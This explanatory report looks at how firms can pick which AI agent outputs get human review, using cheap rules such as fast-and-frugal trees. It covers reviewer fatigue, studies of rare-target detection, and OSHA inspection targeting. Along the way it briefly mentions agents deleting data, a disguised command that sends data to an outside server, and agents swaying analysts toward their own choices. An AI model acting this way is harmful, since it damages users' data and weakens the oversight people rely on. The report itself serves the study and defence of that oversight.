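# Cheap heuristics for deciding which AI agent outputs get human review

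## Why can people check only a few of an AI agent's outputs, and how well do they check them?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, and sending messages. A person sets the goal and the agent picks the steps. A single programming session can involve hundreds of actions. Some are mistakes, and others may serve an attacker who has hidden instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. People who use agents therefore want a human to check at least the parts of the work that could do damage.

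People cannot review every output an AI agent produces, so they need a triage rule, which is any fixed procedure that decides which outputs go to a person. The rule can be a few yes-or-no questions about easily checked facts, known as cues, such as whether the action deletes anything or sends data outside the company. It can also be an elaborate score that a statistical model or a second AI model computes for every output. Whether a few questions are good enough depends on how many outputs people can examine and how much they notice in them.

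### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on itself, though it is probably an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

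Other software teams also struggle to keep up with review. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) reports data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, median review time rose by 441.5%, and the number of code changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros sells tools to these teams, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But developers report a similar problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

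### Three moments for a review

An agent can pause before an action, show a permission prompt, and wait for a person to approve or refuse. This is the only kind of review that can prevent a deletion or a leak. It is also the most tiresome, because the agent has to wait for the answer and the person usually sees one command with little context. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

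A person can also wait for a finished code change and read it before it joins the shared program. The reviewer can see the whole change, run tests on it, and lose little by sending it back. But the reviewer can't see the steps the agent took. The agent may have deleted data or opened a file of passwords along the way, and the finished code will show neither.

The last chance for review comes after the session, when a person can read the log of everything the agent did. The full log gives the reviewer the most context and can reveal harm that the agent spread over several steps that each looked innocent. Review at this stage is too late to stop irreversible actions, but the reviewer can still cancel a leaked password or restore a backup. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agent actions.

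Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. These habits are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

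### The arithmetic of a small budget

A hypothetical firm's agents produce 10,000 outputs a week. An output is whatever unit the firm reviews, such as one action, one code change, one document or one whole session. Fifty of these outputs are risky, meaning that a careful expert with enough time would want them stopped or corrected. The base rate, the share of all outputs that are risky, is therefore 0.5%. The firm's review budget, the number of outputs its people can examine, is 200 a week.

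If the firm picks its 200 outputs at random, it reviews 2% of all outputs and, on average, 2% of the 50 risky ones, which is one. A perfect triage rule would send all 50 to a reviewer and leave 150 reviews for other outputs. Recall at budget, the share of all risky outputs that are reviewed within the budget, is 2% on average for random selection and 100% for perfect triage.

Two other common measures are the false positive rate, which is the share of safe outputs that a rule flags, and precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are risky. When few outputs are risky, a rule can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. Suppose the firm has a rule that flags 40 of the 50 risky outputs and 5% of the 9,950 safe ones, or about 498. It flags about 538 outputs in all, so its precision is about 7%. The review budget covers only 200 of them. If people pick those 200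 at random from the flagged outputs, they will see about 15 risky ones, a recall at budget of 30%. That is still about fifteen times as many as they would find by picking 200 at random from all the outputs.

So far we have counted the risky outputs that reach a person. The firm cares about how many of those the person stops. To estimate that, it needs the reviewer detection rate, which is the chance that someone who examines a risky output recognises it as risky.

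risky outputs caught = risky outputs × recall at budget × reviewer detection rate

If triage sends all 50 of the firm's faulty outputs to reviewers, and the reviewers detect half of them, the firm catches 25. A better triage rule can't recover the other 25, because the reviewers have already seen and missed them.

### What reviewers notice

Anthropic measured something close to this rate for permission prompts. In August 2026 it announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default rely on an automatic check, which it calls auto mode, instead of asking users about each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for this decision, including a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

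The testers did coding work in an environment built only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

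Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and allowed 6 that a person rejected. Subtraction gives the remaining cells.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through (right-hand column), or about 5%. They stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked. A person answering every prompt as a second layer would have added 6 blocks to the check's 937.

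Testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who get through 50 prompts in a session may also have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue can't explain all the missed commands, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

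The 13.6% may not hold in other settings. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing of their own at risk. Each contributed only one dangerous command. The article does not report how many safe commands the testers or the product blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The gap is so wide that its direction is hard to doubt, but the set-up probably had a large effect on the human figure.

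### What users do with real prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. (Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the figure as 93% in March.) This rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts concern safe actions. At the invented firm's base rate, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. The rate is more suspicious alongside other evidence, such as the tester experiment, or the fact that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently can say no to an agent. But the two percentages do not measure the same kind of vigilance, since a user may reject a plan simply because it is not what they had in mind.

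Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against interpreting such behaviour as trust. Repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness, or pressure to keep the work moving.

Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

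This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work or been more skilled at it. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in general use, and a model did the grading. The comparison does show that real harm occurred despite manual approval.

### Other people's tests

In a note also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about attacks on agents, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. He also asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claim that it blocked every attack by hidden instructions in an outside evaluation.

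A browser game provides an independent test of human reviewers. Players approve or deny an AI agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

Players missed 11.7% of the blatantly destructive commands but 35% of those that accessed files outside the task, such as stored passwords. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The command looks like it produces a routine report on a program's size, but the game's history log, just above the prompt, showed that its script sent data to an outside server. Presumably most players read the command and skipped the log.

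Players of the game did much better than Anthropic's testers, who were paid professionals. The commands and the people both differed, so no single cause is certain, but two other differences stand out. Players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of what they saw was a threat. The testers had no such warning and saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Wauters also cautions that threats are rare in daily work, unlike in the game.

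### Why people miss rare things

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists have studied this low-prevalence effect for two decades.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital breast-screening service's normal workload over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1% of what the 14 radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study, but Evans and colleagues argue that this difference should, if anything, have led to fewer misses in the clinic,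 where the radiologists believed the patients were real.

When targets are rare, people become much less willing to say that one is present, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets does not change reliably. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports this from 62 pooled comparisons in 29 publications. It found no significant difference between professionals and novices. It also found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they had been right, which many real reviewers never learn.

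Boredom may also lead people to miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and repeatedly asked them whether they were focused on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the extra misses when Ts were rare. If this also holds for permission prompts, a long run of harmless commands makes a harmful one harder to catch.

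Many of the obvious ways to help people find rare targets have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, including forcing people to wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Adding more targets did help. In their first experiment, they scattered 50 extra displays with known targets among 250 ordinary ones, and people found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from a sense that targets were more common, rather than from the feedback on each planted target. The planted targets helped only if they resembled the real ones, so people who review agent outputs from a queue full of deletions may get better at spotting deletions without getting better at spotting leaks.

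Nearly all of this research uses pictures, but people who review agents' outputs mostly read text. The closest evidence for text comes from an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which three groups sorted email where 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages were malicious. The review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reports that here, too, people were worse at detecting malicious messages when they were rarer.

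Even an attentive reviewer may be swayed by reading the agent's case for its output. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a data problem and a coding agent. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, against 50% by chance. When asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. This is indirect evidence about review, because the analysts were working with the agent rather than reviewing it, and neither option was an error they could have missed.

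### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

At the invented firm, a reviewer checking a random sample sees one risky output in 200. Radiologists and people searching for letters do badly when targets are that rare. With perfect triage, one in four of the 200 outputs reviewed would be risky. The firm could also review fewer than 200, which would spare its reviewers some of the fatigue.

If the detection rate stayed at the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, reviewers would catch about one risky output every seven weeks with random review and about seven a week with perfect triage. If the higher share of risky outputs in the triaged queue also raised the detection rate to the two thirds that the game's players achieved, reviewers would catch about 33 a week with perfect triage. Real triage rules will fall well short of perfect, and both detection rates come from settings unlike the firm's.

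The gain from one catch every seven weeks to about seven a week follows arithmetically if the rule works and reviewers get no worse. The further gain, from seven a week to 33, is an inference. Researchers have measured the effect of rarity on radiologists and on people sorting email, and Anthropic has measured declining vigilance over a run of prompts. None of these studies compared what reviewers of agent outputs caught when some had a triaged queue and others an untriaged one.

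A queue with a higher share of threats may also make people too quick to refuse. Players of Wauters's game were primed to expect threats, and 45% of the time they blocked a harmless command that deletes old build files.

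## How does a fast-and-frugal tree work, and how well does it predict?

A fast-and-frugal tree is a triage rule that checks one cue at a time in a fixed order. At least one result of each check leads to an exit, where the decision is "review" or "pass" regardless of the remaining cues. Both results of the last check lead to exits, so a tree with m cues has m + 1 exits, one for each of the first m − 1 cues and two for the last.

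A fast-and-frugal tree with ten questions has 11 exits, while other decision trees ten questions deep can have up to 1,024, if both answers to every question before the last lead to another question. Laura Martignon and colleagues defined fast-and-frugal trees in 2003, as part of psychological research on simple rules that work well with little information.

### A tree for chest pain

In 1997 Green and Mehr published a tree for deciding which patients with severe chest pain should go to a coronary care unit and which could go to an ordinary hospital bed. Its first question concerns the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace that can rise during a heart attack. Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017), in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, give the results for 89 patients:

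| Question | Answer that ends the process | Decision | Patients | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ST segment raised? | Yes | Coronary care | 33 | 13 |
| Is chest pain the main symptom? | No | Ordinary bed | 29 | 0 |
| Is there any other symptom from a short list? | Yes | Coronary care | 17 | 2 |
| | No | Ordinary bed | 10 | 0 |

The tree sent 50 patients to coronary care: all 15 who had a heart attack and 35 of the 74 who did not. Green and Mehr found the tree more accurate than the doctors' own judgement. It also beat logistic regression, a standard statistical model that multiplies each cue by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The counts probably overstate the tree's accuracy, though, because they come from the same 89 patients whose data were used to build it.

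The tree ignores some information. Two patients had a raised ST segment but neither of the other signs, and neither had a heart attack. Doctors using a table of outcomes for each combination of answers would send the next such patient to an ordinary bed. The tree groups these two with the other 31 patients who had a raised ST segment, 13 of whom had heart attacks, and assigns them all to coronary care. Two patients are weak evidence for an exception, so the tree's cruder answer may well be better.

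Researchers have since built similar trees to detect depression, vulnerable banks and software defects.

### Building a tree from past cases

Building a tree requires choosing and ordering the cues, setting a threshold for each numerical cue, such as how many files a command touches, and deciding which answer to each question ends the process. *FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) describes several methods for building trees and provides software for them. All of the methods need past cases with known outcomes.

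The two oldest methods, max and zig-zag, require little more than counting. Both split each numerical cue at its median, then use two figures for each cue: the share of cases with the danger sign that really are risky, and the share of cases without it that really are safe.

Max ranks the cues by whichever of these two figures is higher. If a cue is better at predicting risk, its presence leads to a "review" exit; if it is better at predicting safety, its absence leads to a "pass" exit. Zig-zag alternates between "review" and "pass" exits, using the remaining cue that best predicts risk for each "review" exit and the one that best predicts safety for each "pass" exit.

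Max would work badly for the invented firm. Only 0.5% of the firm's outputs are risky, so even if a danger sign were useless, outputs without it would be safe 99.5% of the time. Hardly any danger sign predicts risk that accurately when it is present. Every exit before the last question would therefore be "pass", and the tree would flag only the outputs that showed every sign.

Woike and colleagues designed trees that favour the more common answer. For a base rate b below one half, the first k exits all give the common answer, where k is the absolute value of log₂ b, rounded down. k is one at a base rate of 30% and would be seven at the firm's 0.5%. In their tests, these trees made a higher share of correct decisions than any other fast-and-frugal trees. But that share is a poor goal for triage, because a rule that passed everything at the firm would be correct 99.5% of the time and catch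 nothing.

The method that Phillips and colleagues recommend by default, ifan, has a setting for how much a missed case matters. It works in five steps:

1. Take each cue alone, try up to 20 thresholds, and keep the one that best separates risky cases from safe ones.
2. Rank the cues by how well they do this, and keep the best four at most.
3. Leave the cues in that order and build a tree for every possible pattern of exits. Each of the first m − 1 cues can have a "review" exit or a "pass" exit, so there are 2^(m−1) trees. Four cues give eight.
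4. Delete questions near the bottom of a tree that reach fewer than 10% of the cases.
5. Choose the tree with the highest weighted accuracy.

weighted accuracy = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of risky cases that the tree flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it passes. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. When w is 0.5, sensitivity and specificity count equally, and the measure is called balanced accuracy.

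When risky outputs are rare, weighting sensitivity and specificity equally can justify flagging many safe outputs to catch one risky one. At the invented firm, flagging one more of the 50 risky outputs raises sensitivity by 1/50, while flagging one more of the 9,950 safe outputs lowers specificity by 1/9,950. With w at 0.5, a tree could therefore flag 199 more safe outputs to catch one more risky one without lowering its score. Those 199 would use up nearly the whole weekly budget. With w at 0.1, it could flag only about 22 more safe outputs for each additional risky one.

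Max, zig-zag and ifan all evaluate each cue independently of the others. A variant called dfan recalculates the thresholds and the ranking after each question, using only the cases that are still undecided, so it can find a cue that is useless in general but informative about those cases. In tests by Phillips and colleagues, this recalculation made practically no difference to the results, perhaps because interactions between cues were weak in their data or too hard to estimate reliably.

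Some newer work limits one kind of error directly instead of weighting it. In *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, Ek and Zachariah (2025) use fast-and-frugal trees to decide which patients should receive an aggressive treatment. Their method learns trees from one part of the data, then uses the other part to choose a tree that, with high probability, keeps the share of treated patients who do not benefit below a set limit. A firm might want a similar limit on the share of reviews that go to safe outputs. The experiments illustrate the method and do not compare trees with more complex rules.

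### A tree for the invented firm

Suppose the invented firm reviews single actions and uses a tree with three questions. All the counts below are invented too.

| Question | Answer that ends the process | Decision | Outputs | Risky outputs | Share risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action irreversible? | Yes | Review | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |
| Does it stay inside the project folder? | Yes | Pass | 9,000 | 6 | 0.07% |
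| Did the user name the target? | No | Review | 280 | 18 | 6.4% |
| | Yes | Pass | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

The tree flags 400 outputs, and 38 of them are risky. Its precision is therefore 9.5%, 19 times the base rate. It misses 12 risky outputs, six inside the project folder and six outside it with a target the user had named.

The firm can review only 200 of the 400 flagged outputs. If it chose them at random, reviewers would see 19 risky outputs on average. It can do better by using the tree's exits as a rough ranking. Reviewers first examine all 120 irreversible actions, which include 20 risky ones. They then review 80 outputs drawn at random from the 280 at the other "review" exit, which contain 18 risky ones, and can expect to find about 5. The total is about 25 risky outputs, a recall at budget of 50%, compared with 2% for a random draw from all outputs.

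The tree doesn't determine which 80 of those 280 outputs to choose, because it gives all outputs at the same exit the same rank and the budget covers only part of this group. The firm could ask a further question about those 280 or use a more elaborate score for them alone.

On average, the tree needs about 2.1 answers per output, and only 880 of the 10,000 outputs reach the last question. The order of the questions therefore matters if some cues take more work or money to check than others. A program can easily check whether a file lies inside a folder, but finding out whether the user named the target may require an AI model to read the conversation. The standard methods for building trees ignore these differences. In a heart-disease example from Phillips and colleagues, the ifan method put a $102.90 test first and a $1 question second, although the two were about equally accurate.

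Separate exits also make errors easier to trace. If the tree starts to miss more risky outputs, the firm can check which exit they went through.

### How the order of exits sets the number of flags

Three cues in a fixed order allow four possible trees, because the first two questions can each have either kind of exit. The invented firm uses three danger signs, which can occur in eight combinations: the action is irreversible, it reaches outside the project folder, and the user did not name its target.

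| First exit | Second exit | The tree flags an output if | Combinations flagged | Equivalent score (4, 2 and 1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | it shows all three signs | 1 of 8 | 7 |
| Pass | Review | it is irreversible and shows at least one other sign | 3 of 8 | 5 or more |
| Review | Pass | it is irreversible, or shows both other signs | 5 of 8 | 3 or more |
| Review | Review | it shows any sign | 7 of 8 | 1 or more |

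The firm's tree and Green and Mehr's tree are both in the third row. Each tree flags everything that the tree above it flags, and more, so each step down the table catches at least as many risky outputs and flags at least as many safe ones. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011) worked out the general rule in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*. When two trees use the same cues in the same order, the one that flags more is the one with "review" at the first exit where they differ. They also found that how well a tree tells risky cases from safe ones depends mostly on the cues and little on the exits.

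The last column shows that a tree gives the same decisions as a weighted sum. An output gets 4 points if its action is irreversible, 2 if the action reaches outside the folder, and 1 if the user did not name the target. The firm's tree flags exactly the outputs that score 3 or more. Woike and colleagues state more generally that every fast-and-frugal tree matches a weighted sum in which each weight is larger than all the later weights put together, and that every such sum with a cut-off matches a tree.

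Under weights like these, later cues cannot outweigh an earlier one, even combined. For example, an irreversible action inside the folder on a target the user named scores 4, while a reversible action outside the folder on a target nobody mentioned scores 3. Ordinary logistic regression has no such restriction, so several minor cues can together outweigh a major one.

### Why ignoring cues can improve predictions

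Past cases contain both lasting patterns and coincidences. A flexible rule can fit both, and then it does very well on the cases it was built from but worse on new ones, because the coincidences do not repeat. Statisticians call this overfitting. To check for it, researchers build a rule from one part of the data and test it on the rest.

The most flexible rule is a table of every combination of cues. To judge a new patient, a doctor would look up how many past patients with the same combination had the disease. No rule that uses the same cues can beat this table on the patients already in it. But with ten yes-or-no cues the table has 1,024 rows, and many will hold two patients or fewer.

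Woike and colleagues tested such tables on 11 medical datasets with between 62 and 768 cases each. They compared the tables with nine ways of building fast-and-frugal trees and with naive Bayes, a method that combines the evidence from every cue as if the cues were independent. For each dataset, they drew a random sample of the cases, built the rules from it and tested them on the remaining cases. They repeated this 2,500 times at each of three sample sizes.

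They judged the table over a range of cut-offs, from cautious to lenient, and plotted the share of sick patients it caught against the share of healthy ones it flagged. Training on half the data gave 99 results for trees, one for each building method on each dataset. Of these, 74 were better than the table's curve, 19 were on it and six were worse. Naive Bayes also beat the table in most cases, and the trees came close to naive Bayes on nine of the 11 datasets.

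The trees look weaker if we count only the share of correct decisions. By that measure, naive Bayes was best at every sample size, about five percentage points ahead of the table. Most kinds of tree did no better than the table, and the best trees took account of the base rate. Whether trees beat the table therefore depends on the measure, but naive Bayes does well on both.

Laskey and Martignon, in *Comparing Fast and Frugal Trees and Bayesian Networks for Risk Assessment* (2014), used the same 11 datasets to compare trees with logistic regression, naive Bayes and CART, a standard method for building larger decision trees. They trained the rules on 15%, 50% or 90% of the cases. Naive Bayes was again the most accurate, but all the methods had similar accuracy. With 15% of the data (between 9 and about 115 cases), one type of fast-and-frugal tree did better than both logistic regression and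 CART. In the simulations by Luan and colleagues, trees also did better than more complex models when there were fewer than roughly 80 cases to learn from.

The small-sample results matter for agents because few firms will have many confirmed examples of risky outputs. If the invented firm spent a year's budget on random reviews, only about 52 of the 10,400 outputs reviewed would be risky. If its reviewers recognised only 13.6% of those, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the firm would have about seven known examples. That is far too few to estimate dozens of weights. Even the order of three cues would be unreliable, and the firm might do better to choose the cues by judgement. The medical samples were small too, but at least a quarter of the cases in each dataset were positive, so they do not show how well trees predict with thousands of safe examples and a handful of risky ones.

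### The test on ten datasets

Phillips and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They used ten public datasets on subjects including heart disease, credit, voting and whether a room was occupied. The datasets had 68 to 17,895 cases and 6 to 280 cues. For each dataset, they built the rules on a random half of the cases, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. They scored every method on balanced accuracy, where a coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect rule gets 1.

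| Method | How it combines cues | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-and-frugal tree (ifan) | Asks up to four questions | 0.83 |
| Random forest | Takes a vote among many large decision trees | 0.83 |
| Regularised logistic regression | Adds weighted cues, with a penalty on large weights | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | Adds weighted cues | 0.82 |
| CART | Builds one larger decision tree | 0.80 |
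| Naive Bayes | Treats cues as independent evidence | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | Draws a boundary between the two groups | 0.86 (eight datasets only) |

The trees used 1.76 cues per case on average and ignored 87% of the available information. On the eight datasets that the support vector machine completed, the trees averaged 0.85, while the support vector machine and random forests each averaged 0.86. The overall averages, in which the support vector machine seems to be ahead, aren't directly comparable because its software kept crashing on two other datasets, and the trees scored below their own average on one of those.

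The trees did better than other methods on some datasets and worse on others. On a dataset about yeast proteins, they beat every other method, with 0.74 against 0.71 for the next best. On heart disease they scored 0.78, while several methods reached 0.81 or 0.82. For room occupancy they scored 0.96 and most of the others scored 0.99, which means the trees' average error rate was about four times as high as theirs.

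The test favoured the trees in two ways. First, the software for ordinary logistic regression could not handle a category in the test half that was absent from the training half, such as a rare diagnosis. Whenever this happened, the researchers set the model's prediction to "no" for every case, which must have lowered its average. The regularised version is therefore the fairer comparison, and it tied with the trees.

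The other advantage came from the scoring. Ifan picks its thresholds, cues and final tree by balanced accuracy, which was also the measure for the contest. The other methods ran on their default settings, which generally optimize something else, such as the overall share of correct answers. When positive cases are uncommon, a method can get a high share of answers right by predicting "no" too often, but this lowers its balanced accuracy. Only 16% of the cases in the yeast dataset were positive, so this may explain part of the trees' win there. Adjusting the other methods' cut-offs might have removed this advantage.

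The method used to build the tree also matters. In a separate comparison of building methods on the same datasets, ifan and dfan averaged 0.81, zig-zag 0.75 and max 0.64. The gap between the best and worst methods was far larger than the gap between ifan and the support vector machine. Max and zig-zag, which had no limit on tree length, used more cues per case but predicted less well.

The results suggest that, on ordinary prediction problems, a well-built tree with at most four questions usually comes within a few points of much more complex methods. They do not show that trees are better, and tuning the complex methods would probably widen the gap somewhat.

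### Where trees do badly

Some sensible rules cannot take the form of a fast-and-frugal tree. Suppose the firm wanted to flag any output with at least two of its three danger signs. In a fast-and-frugal tree, at least one answer to the first question must be enough to decide whether to flag the output. Here neither answer is enough, because an output with the first sign may have no others, and an output without it may have both of the others.

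The same difficulty grows with the number of cues. Phillips and colleagues describe an invented dataset with ten equally weak cues whose sum predicts a great deal. Logistic regression would do well if it had enough cases to learn from, but a tree that uses only a few of the cues would do poorly. If the cues' weights instead fell steeply, from 100 to 50 to 25 and so on, a tree could do well with the first three, because the rest would rarely change the answer.

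A 2015 simulation by Woike, Hoffrage and Petty, as described by Woike and colleagues, fits this reasoning. Simulated venture capitalists chose business plans and learned from the results. When all the cues were equally informative, the fast-and-frugal tree performed very poorly, and a rule that simply counted the favourable cues did best, ahead of logistic regression and CART. When a few cues were much more informative than the rest, the tree did best.

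A count that beats a tree is still a simple rule, since counting danger signs is just as easy as following a tree. Which one works better for agents' outputs may depend on whether risk comes from a few strong signs or many weak ones. A tree suits actions like deleting a live database, which is dangerous whatever else is true of the action. An agent that leaks data through a series of harmless-looking steps may show only weak signs at each one. A count or a weighted score may therefore work better than a tree for whole sessions, but that is a guess about agents that these experiments didn't test.

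### From yes-or-no answers to a review budget

None of these comparisons measured recall at budget, and all used problems where positive cases were fairly common. Base rates ranged from 10% to 61% in the ten datasets and from about 26% to 84% in the 11 medical datasets, compared with 0.5% at the invented firm.

At such a low base rate, a good balanced accuracy can be as uninformative as a low false positive rate. A rule that flagged 83% of the firm's risky outputs and passed 83% of its safe ones would match the trees' average balanced accuracy in the larger test. It would flag about 1,730 outputs a week, and a random 200 of those would include about five risky ones.

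Balanced accuracy can also favour the wrong tree. Only 8.8% of the firm's outputs reach the third question, so ifan's default settings would delete it for reaching fewer than 10%. The shorter tree would send every irreversible action and everything outside the project folder to review, a total of 1,000 outputs, 44 of them risky. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.89, against 0.86 for the tree with three questions. But with 200 reviews, reviewers would see only about 22 risky outputs using the shorter tree, against 25 using the longer one. A firm that uses this software should therefore change the default and compare trees by how many risky outputs they find within the review budget.

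Elaborate methods such as logistic regression and naive Bayes give each output its own probability, so a firm can sort the outputs and review the top 200. If the budget changes to 150 or 300, it only has to move the cut-off. The tests could not show this advantage because they turned the probabilities into a "yes" or a "no", except where Woike and colleagues varied the cut-off for naive Bayes. There, the trees often matched naive Bayes at one cut-off, but naive Bayes could also be used at the others.

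How much this helps the firm depends on how well a score can rank the 280 outputs from which reviewers draw 80. If the score ranks them no better than chance, reviewers still see about 25 risky outputs in total. If it places all 18 risky outputs of the 280 among the first 80, reviewers see 38.

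## With a fixed number of inspections, do simple rules find as much as elaborate scores?

Like the invented firm, government inspectors can check only a small share of what they are responsible for. So the fair way to compare two methods of choosing where to inspect is to give both the same number of visits and count what each one finds. Where researchers have done this, the simple rule has usually found at least 85% of what the elaborate one found. Replacing human habit with any rule based on data often made a much bigger difference than replacing a simple rule with a complex one.

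### Workplace safety

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces it oversees. From 1999 to 2014, its largest inspection programme used a simple rule to choose them. OSHA collected injury figures from tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries, ranked the workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers, and put roughly the worst 3,500 on a target list. The figures were two years old by then. For example, a workplace could get onto the 2008 list if it had at least 11 injuries per 100 workers in 2006 that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer.

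Most local offices could not get through their whole list, so software randomly picked which workplaces to inspect. This let researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were skipped by chance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They also estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved with other targets. The multiples below come from their paper, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), and the last column multiplies each by the average of 2.4.

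| How OSHA picks workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme | Injuries prevented per 1,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| High injury rate two years ago, then by chance | 1.0 times | 2,400 |
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times | about 4,600 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times | about 5,000 |
| Most injuries preventable by an inspection, as estimated by machine learning | 2.2 times | about 5,300 |

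Using four years of injury records instead of one captures three quarters of the improvement that the best model offers. Injuries at a single workplace vary a lot from year to year, so a list based on one year includes many workplaces that were unlucky. The four-year rule may also have benefited from its choice of measure. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, but the researchers judged results by injuries prevented. If the four-year rule ranked workplaces by number of injuries, as its description suggests, it would have favoured large ones, where a 9% fall prevents more injuries.

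In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers urge OSHA to adopt machine learning and do not mention that the four-year rule did nearly as well. An outside economist, writing in Conversable Economist, calls the extra gain from machine learning modest. The economist suggests using such models to find out how much better an agency could do, then looking for a rule that achieves most of that improvement and that officials can explain.

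The researchers value the benefit of an average inspection at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection costs OSHA. At that rate, the remaining gap between 1.9 and 2.2 is worth about $37,500 per inspection, so an agency that already has the data might reasonably pay for the better model.

The main weakness is that nobody ran the alternative programmes. The estimates rest on workplaces that were already on OSHA's lists and on injuries that employers reported themselves. They also assume that a new rule would not change how uninspected workplaces behave. Johnson and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cut-off for the list. Those just above it were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but those above it that were not inspected had no fewer injuries the next year than those just below. The machine-learning results also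 held up when the models used only data that OSHA would have had at the time.

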